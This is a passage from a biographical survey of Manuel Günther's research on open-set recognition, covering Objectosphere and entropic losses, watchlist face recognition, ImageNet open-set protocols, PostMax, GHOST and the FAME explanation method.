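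The results on photographs were weaker. In the test with house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than softmax trained without negatives. Multiplying each Objectosphere score by the length of the feature raised the result from 0.34 to 0.39, the best in that test, but the network still rejected or misclassified most of the known pictures. These 2018 tests used small networks and small images. Günther's group later tested the losses on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

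Dhamija and colleagues also found that a digit network trained with letters as negatives could reject photographs too, but one trained with photographs could not reject letters. Letters and digits consist of similar strokes, so the network has to learn fine distinctions to separate them, whereas a photograph is easy to tell from a digit. A designer therefore needs negatives that resemble the known classes, and has to guess in advance which confusing inputs will turn up. Objectosphere also requires suitable values for λ and ξ. The team suggested finding them by training with half of the negative classes and testing on the other half, although this takes more computing.

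The losses also proved useful outside image recognition. In *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021), Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues used them to identify 20 amino acids from the light they scatter, with ten other chemicals as negatives and ten more as unknowns. Softmax with a threshold of 0.99 misclassified 10% of the unknown spectra as amino acids and left 7% of the amino acid spectra unclassified. Objectosphere misclassified none of the unknown spectra and left only 0.26% of the amino acid spectra unclassified. However, the test included only ten unknown chemicals, and many more would be present in a clinic.

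### Back to the watchlist

Training a whole face recognition network takes too long to repeat every time somebody joins a watchlist. Operators therefore use a network trained without images of the people on the list or images from their own cameras, and it wrongly matches some passers-by to wanted people. In *Watchlist Adaptation: Protecting the Innocent*, Günther, Dhamija and Boult (2020) give the example of travellers detained at an airport until somebody establishes who they are.

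Their solution leaves the large network unchanged and adds a few layers on top, which they train with the Objectosphere loss. These layers quickly learn to produce long features for people on the list and short ones for strangers and background regions. On the UCCS campus pictures, the adapted system did much better than the original network, largely because it rejected regions that were not faces. It also did better than earlier open-set methods. A similarity measure designed for the new features worked much better than the direct predictions of the added layers. Rafael Vareto of the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil continued this work with Günther and Boult in *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023).

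Thresholds remain a problem in face identification. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, cite Günther's 2017 finding that EVM probabilities work better than raw scores, but object that the EVM still needs a threshold on a number derived from scores, which change with image quality. In their experiments with police photographs, a threshold set on good pictures worked almost perfectly on other good pictures, but accepted fewer than 2% of the enrolled people when they reduced the test pictures to 14 × 14 pixels and enlarged them again. They also object that Objectosphere and similar losses require negatives that represent the strangers a system will meet, which nobody has in advance.

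Pangelinan and colleagues propose replacing the threshold with agreement among ten networks that are identical except for their random starting weights. Each network searches the list separately, and the system accepts a match only if all ten rank the same person first. With the worst pictures, this rule accepted matches for 28% to 46% of the enrolled people, depending on the list, and at least 97% of those matches were correct. It rejected 97% to 98% of strangers. On good pictures it was worse than a threshold, since it wrongly matched about 6% to 8% of strangers, compared with less than 1%. At Günther's imaginary airport that would mean six to eight false alarms a minute, so the rule is better suited to investigating one blurred picture than to monitoring a crowd. The researchers tested it only on photographs of Black men that they had degraded artificially, and real surveillance pictures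 vary in more ways at once.

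## Open-set research, teaching and public positions in Zurich

Günther took up his post at the Department of Informatics on 1 July 2020, where he led the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Group. According to the University of Zurich's notice *Manuel Günther becomes Assistant Professor for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, he planned to continue working on classification of the unknown and automatic face recognition. He also became an area editor of the journal *Pattern Recognition*.

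Master's students wrote some of the group's software. The University of Zurich's *Master Projects* lists 15 completed projects under Günther. In one of them, Yu Linghu and Xinyi Zhang built a package for face detection and recognition with deep networks in Bob, the toolkit from Idiap. Both then worked on the 2022 comparison of face recognition networks and later published more with Günther. A university grant for doctoral candidates supported Zhang's latest paper. Other students moved the old Gabor wavelets to a modern deep learning library, tested how vision-language models handle unknown inputs, and classified sleep stages from brain signals.

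### Three tests on ImageNet

The Colorado experiments with the entropic open-set loss, which trains a network to give negatives equal scores for all known classes, had used small images and few classes. The unknown inputs often came from a different image collection, which can make them easy to reject. In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) wanted a more realistic test that also let them control how similar the unknown classes were to the known ones. They started from Annesha Bhoumik's master's thesis.

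They sorted the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree (a beagle is a hunting dog, which is a dog, which is an animal). They built three tests from this tree.

| Test | Known classes | Negatives, seen in training | Unknown classes, seen only in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
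| P2 | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 31 other kinds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from the same groups | 164 classes from the same groups |

P1 is hard as a closed-set problem because many dogs look alike, but telling a dog from a vehicle should be easy. In P3, the known classes differ clearly from each other, but each has similar classes among the unknown ones, so separating known from unknown should be harder than telling the known classes apart.

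Palechor and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways: with plain softmax and no negatives, with a background class for the negatives, and with the entropic loss. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) used the same three training methods in a larger comparison. The table gives the correct classification rates when the network wrongly accepts 10% of the images it should reject.

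| Images to reject | Plain softmax | Background class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, negatives | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| P1, unknown | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| P2, negatives | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| P2, unknown | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| P3, negatives | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| P3, unknown | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The negatives in this table are new pictures of classes that the network saw in training. The entropic loss improved the result on them by more than 0.2 in every test. The gain on unknown classes was 0.12 in P1 and only 0.03 to 0.04 in the other two. The network had mostly learned to reject the negative classes it had seen rather than unfamiliar things in general. Palechor and colleagues concluded that neither the background class nor the entropic loss was ready for real-world use when known and unknown classes are similar.

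Even the gain in P1 depends partly on when training stops. All the networks in the table went through the training data 120 times. When Palechor and colleagues instead stopped the plain softmax network after 20 passes, its correct classification rate at a false positive rate of 0.01 rose from 0.33 to 0.54, about the same as the best network with the entropic loss. They used negatives to choose the stopping point, but not to train the network. In P2, stopping early lowered the rate from 0.19 to 0.13.

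### Fifteen combinations

Methods that work on the outputs of a trained network might still improve the result. Bisgin and colleagues therefore combined each of the three kinds of training with five ways of scoring an image, giving 15 combinations for each test. Two are simple thresholds, on the highest softmax score and on the highest logit. The others are OpenMax, the Extreme Value Machine (EVM) and PROSER, which trains the network further on artificial negatives made by mixing the internal features of two known classes.

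The extra work improved the results in P1. At a false positive rate of 0.01, a threshold on the plain network's softmax score gave a correct classification rate of 0.32, while OpenMax with the entropic network reached 0.59, the best of all 15 combinations. But in P3, every combination scored between 0.52 and 0.57 at a false positive rate of 0.1, and none clearly beat the softmax threshold.

The EVM, which had done well on faces in Colorado, did badly here. On the entropic network in P1 it reached 0.03, compared with 0.59 for OpenMax at the same false positive rate. Bisgin and colleagues suspect that the way it draws its boundaries is to blame. The EVM measures distances between known classes and relies on unknown inputs lying at similar distances, whereas OpenMax uses only the spread within each class. They had also tuned the EVM's settings on negatives, which in P1 look quite unlike the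 unknown classes. The evaluation used only one type of network, so others might produce a different ranking.

### Is a good classifier enough?

These results seem to support Sagar Vaze and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that a good closed-set classifier with a threshold on its logits is sufficient, and that special open-set methods add little.

Part of the dispute is about measurement. Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In all three ImageNet tests, thresholding the logits gave the highest AUROC, as expected from Vaze's argument. But the AUROC does not measure whether known images are assigned to the right class, and it averages over all thresholds, including ones too low for practical use. In P1, with the entropic network,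 the logits had an AUROC of 0.98 and OpenMax 0.95. Yet when the threshold let through only one unknown image in a thousand, OpenMax classified 36% of the known images correctly and the logits only 21%. Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC for open-set recognition.

The other part of the argument is that better networks help more than special training. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) accept this in *GHOST*, a paper Günther co-wrote with his former colleagues in Colorado. They favour post-processing because large networks improve quickly and a special loss requires expensive retraining of each new one, while a post-processing method can use any published network as it is. Like OpenMax, however, such a method cannot separate inputs whose deep features coincide.

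### PostMax

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, again with Günther and Terrance Boult, presented the first of these newer methods, PostMax, in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024). They had noticed that in modern large networks the deep features of unknown images were longer than those of known ones, the reverse of the pattern in the small networks of 2018. PostMax divides an image's highest logit by the length of its deep feature, which lowers the score if the feature is unusually long, and then converts the result to a probability.

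The same paper proposed a stricter test, operational open-set accuracy. The engineer must use known images and a stand-in set of unknown ones to choose the threshold before seeing the test data. Günther had followed the same rule for face recognition at Idiap.

PostMax relies on unknown features being long. In *COSTARR* (2025), a later paper without Günther, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for every network, and that where unknown features are shorter, dividing by their length makes the results worse. They tested five networks on NINCO, a collection of images chosen to contain no ImageNet classes. With the older ResNet-50, PostMax had an operational accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.68 for a plain softmax threshold. On the four newer networks, PostMax did better than the threshold, but their own method did better still. PostMax is still used for comparison,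 for example in *SmoothOperator* (2026).

### How GHOST works

GHOST (Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique) replaces the single length with a separate description of each class. For every class and every entry of the deep feature, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ that define a Gaussian, or bell curve, from the training images that the network classified correctly.

When a new image arrives, the network picks the class with the highest logit l, as it always does. GHOST then adds up how far the image's deep feature F lies from the averages of that class, measuring each entry in standard deviations:

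s = Σ |F_d − μ_d| / σ_d, summed over all entries d

score = l / s

Suppose a feature has only two entries, and the training images of hammerhead sharks have means of 4 and 2 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A new picture with the feature (5, 2.5) deviates from the means by 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, so s, their sum, is 1.5. A picture of some other shark, with the feature (8, 5), deviates by 2 and 6, so s is 8. If the network gives both pictures a hammerhead logit of 12, a threshold on the logit cannot separate them. GHOST divides the logit by s, which gives the first picture a score of 12 / 1.5 = 8 and the second 12 / 8 = 1.5, so any threshold between these values rejects only the second. In a real network with 1,280 entries, s would be around 1,000 for an ordinary known image, but only the comparison between images matters.

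GHOST's formula is close to the one Günther used for Gabor graphs in 2009, and neither accounts for how features vary together. Unlike the earlier method, GHOST uses the result to correct the output of a network that has already learned its features.

GHOST has no settings to tune, unlike OpenMax and the EVM. It is also less sensitive to mislabelled training images, because the other two methods fit their curves to the most extreme examples, where a single wrong label can dominate. GHOST assumes bell curves, and Rabinowitz and colleagues checked this assumption with a standard statistical test on every class and entry. The test rejected it for about 3% of the curves in each of their two main networks and 8% in an older network, DenseNet-121.

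### What GHOST achieved

The table gives the AUROC for MAE-H, a large vision transformer and one of the two main networks, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes treated as known. The nearest-neighbour method scores an image by how close its deep features are to those of training images.

| Unknown images | GHOST | Highest softmax score | Highest logit | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
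| OpenImage-O | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-21K, harder set | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-21K, easier set | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

GHOST came first on three of the four collections and second, behind nearest neighbours, on the easier ImageNet-21K set. The ImageNet-21K result may not mean much because, according to the COSTARR paper, more than 40% of the test material overlaps with the 1,000 known classes, so a method can lose points for correctly recognising a known object. NINCO, where GHOST had its clearest lead, is the more trustworthy test.

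The GHOST paper also reports a measure that avoids the faults Bisgin and colleagues describe in the AUROC. It sets the threshold so that the network keeps 95% of its closed-set accuracy, then gives the percentage of unknown images that the network still accepts. On NINCO, GHOST accepted 35%, compared with 51% for a threshold on either the softmax score or the logit. This comparison is the best answer to Vaze's objection, because the classifier is the same in each case and only the score differs. Much work remains, since a system that accepts a third of unknown images is of little use for keeping them out.

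GHOST's advantage depends on the network. On DenseNet-121, the least accurate network tested, a threshold on the logits did slightly better than GHOST on the easier ImageNet-21K set, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.77. Rabinowitz and colleagues advise users to run the test for bell curves on their own network first.

GHOST also made the effect of a strict threshold more even across classes. A network gives some classes lower scores than others even when its answers are right, so raising a common threshold rejects images from those classes first, which an overall accuracy figure hides. Rabinowitz and colleagues computed the correct classification rate for each class and divided the standard deviation of these rates by their mean, so zero would mean that all classes had the same rate. At a threshold that let through 10% of NINCO's images, the result was 0.21 for GHOST, 0.45 for the softmax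 score and 0.50 for the logits. Because GHOST measures each image against the normal spread of its own class, it penalizes classes with varied images less. The gap persisted on DenseNet-121, where GHOST's overall results were weaker.

Rabinowitz and colleagues call this fairness, but they did not test groups of people. Their classes are mostly animals and objects, which they use as a stand-in for applications where unequal treatment would matter.

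### Faces and explanations

In separate work on faces, Günther's group studied unequal treatment of people. The University of Zurich's publication list for 2024 includes a paper with Idiap on score normalisation (rescaling similarity scores) for demographic fairness, and one by Zhang, Johanna Bieri and Günther on biased classifiers of facial attributes. It also includes the third watchlist challenge, which continued the campus competitions from Colorado. In 2023, a study of errors and inconsistencies in the attribute labels of CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity pictures, won a best paper award at a conference workshop.

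His most recent work with Zhang, *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026), presents a method for marking the parts of an image on which a network's decision depends. The usual tool, Grad-CAM, takes a coarse grid of features from deep inside the network, often 7 × 7 cells. It identifies which cells matter and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. This assumes that each cell depends only on the patch of image beneath it.

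FAME works on the pixels directly, and it does so with a method of attack. In Colorado, Andras Rozsa, Günther and Boult had developed LOTS, which alters an image in many tiny steps until a network mistakes it for something else. Each step is

x ← x − η · g / max|g|

where x is the image, g shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's output, and η is 1/255, so the most influential pixel changes by about one level of brightness. FAME takes 500 such steps to lower the logit of the correct class or, for faces, the similarity of two pictures. It then subtracts the original image from the altered one and blurs the difference. The pixels that had to change most are the ones the decision relied on.

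Zhang and Günther first used this to check the assumption behind Grad-CAM. They altered pictures to push the output of a single grid cell towards zero and looked at where the changes appeared. In deep networks, the changes spread far beyond the patch under the cell. In face networks, cells at the top of the grid even depended on the middle of the face. The paper shows this for only a few pictures, but that is enough to prove that the assumption can fail.

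Results on 5,000 ImageNet pictures were mixed. Zhang and Günther removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how much the network's performance dropped. With 10% of the pixels removed, the drop was 0.43 for FAME and 0.27 for Grad-CAM, so FAME was better at finding the few most important pixels. With half removed, a variant called FullGradCAM did slightly better than FAME. FullGradCAM's maps also overlapped more with the objects (49% against 46%), though a network does not have to use the whole object to recognise it. On faces, FAME usually matched or beat its competitors, often by small margins. FAME's 500 steps make it slow, and Zhang and Günther acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to measure how good an explanation is.

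Günther's medical collaborations in these years included work on synthetic computed tomography images for radiotherapy, tuberculosis detection in chest X-rays, and *GARLIC* (2026), a model for measurements taken in intensive care.

### Public positions and departure

In July 2025 Günther began a one-year project to turn the group's open-set code into a general toolbox. His team writes on the University of Zurich web page *OpenOSR* that it wants people to know that machine learning does not suit every scenario, especially when a system may encounter unexpected inputs. The team also says that existing benchmarks are usually too simple or too artificial, and that they cover only a few kinds of data. The toolbox offers several open-set and anomaly detection methods with tests that others can repeat. The team aimed to add other kinds of data and newer large models, and invited researchers to try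 the methods on their own real problems.

He also wrote an article for general readers on face recognition and investigators, which the magazine *Schweizer Monat* published in 2022. The OpenOSR page and the GHOST paper take no position on extinction risk, advanced AI or its regulation.

The project and Günther's post were both due to end in June 2026. Günther wrote on the University of Zurich page for his master's projects that the department had decided it did not need his contribution, so he had to leave and could offer no new topics. According to his university biography, he was looking for a professorship that matched his expertise.
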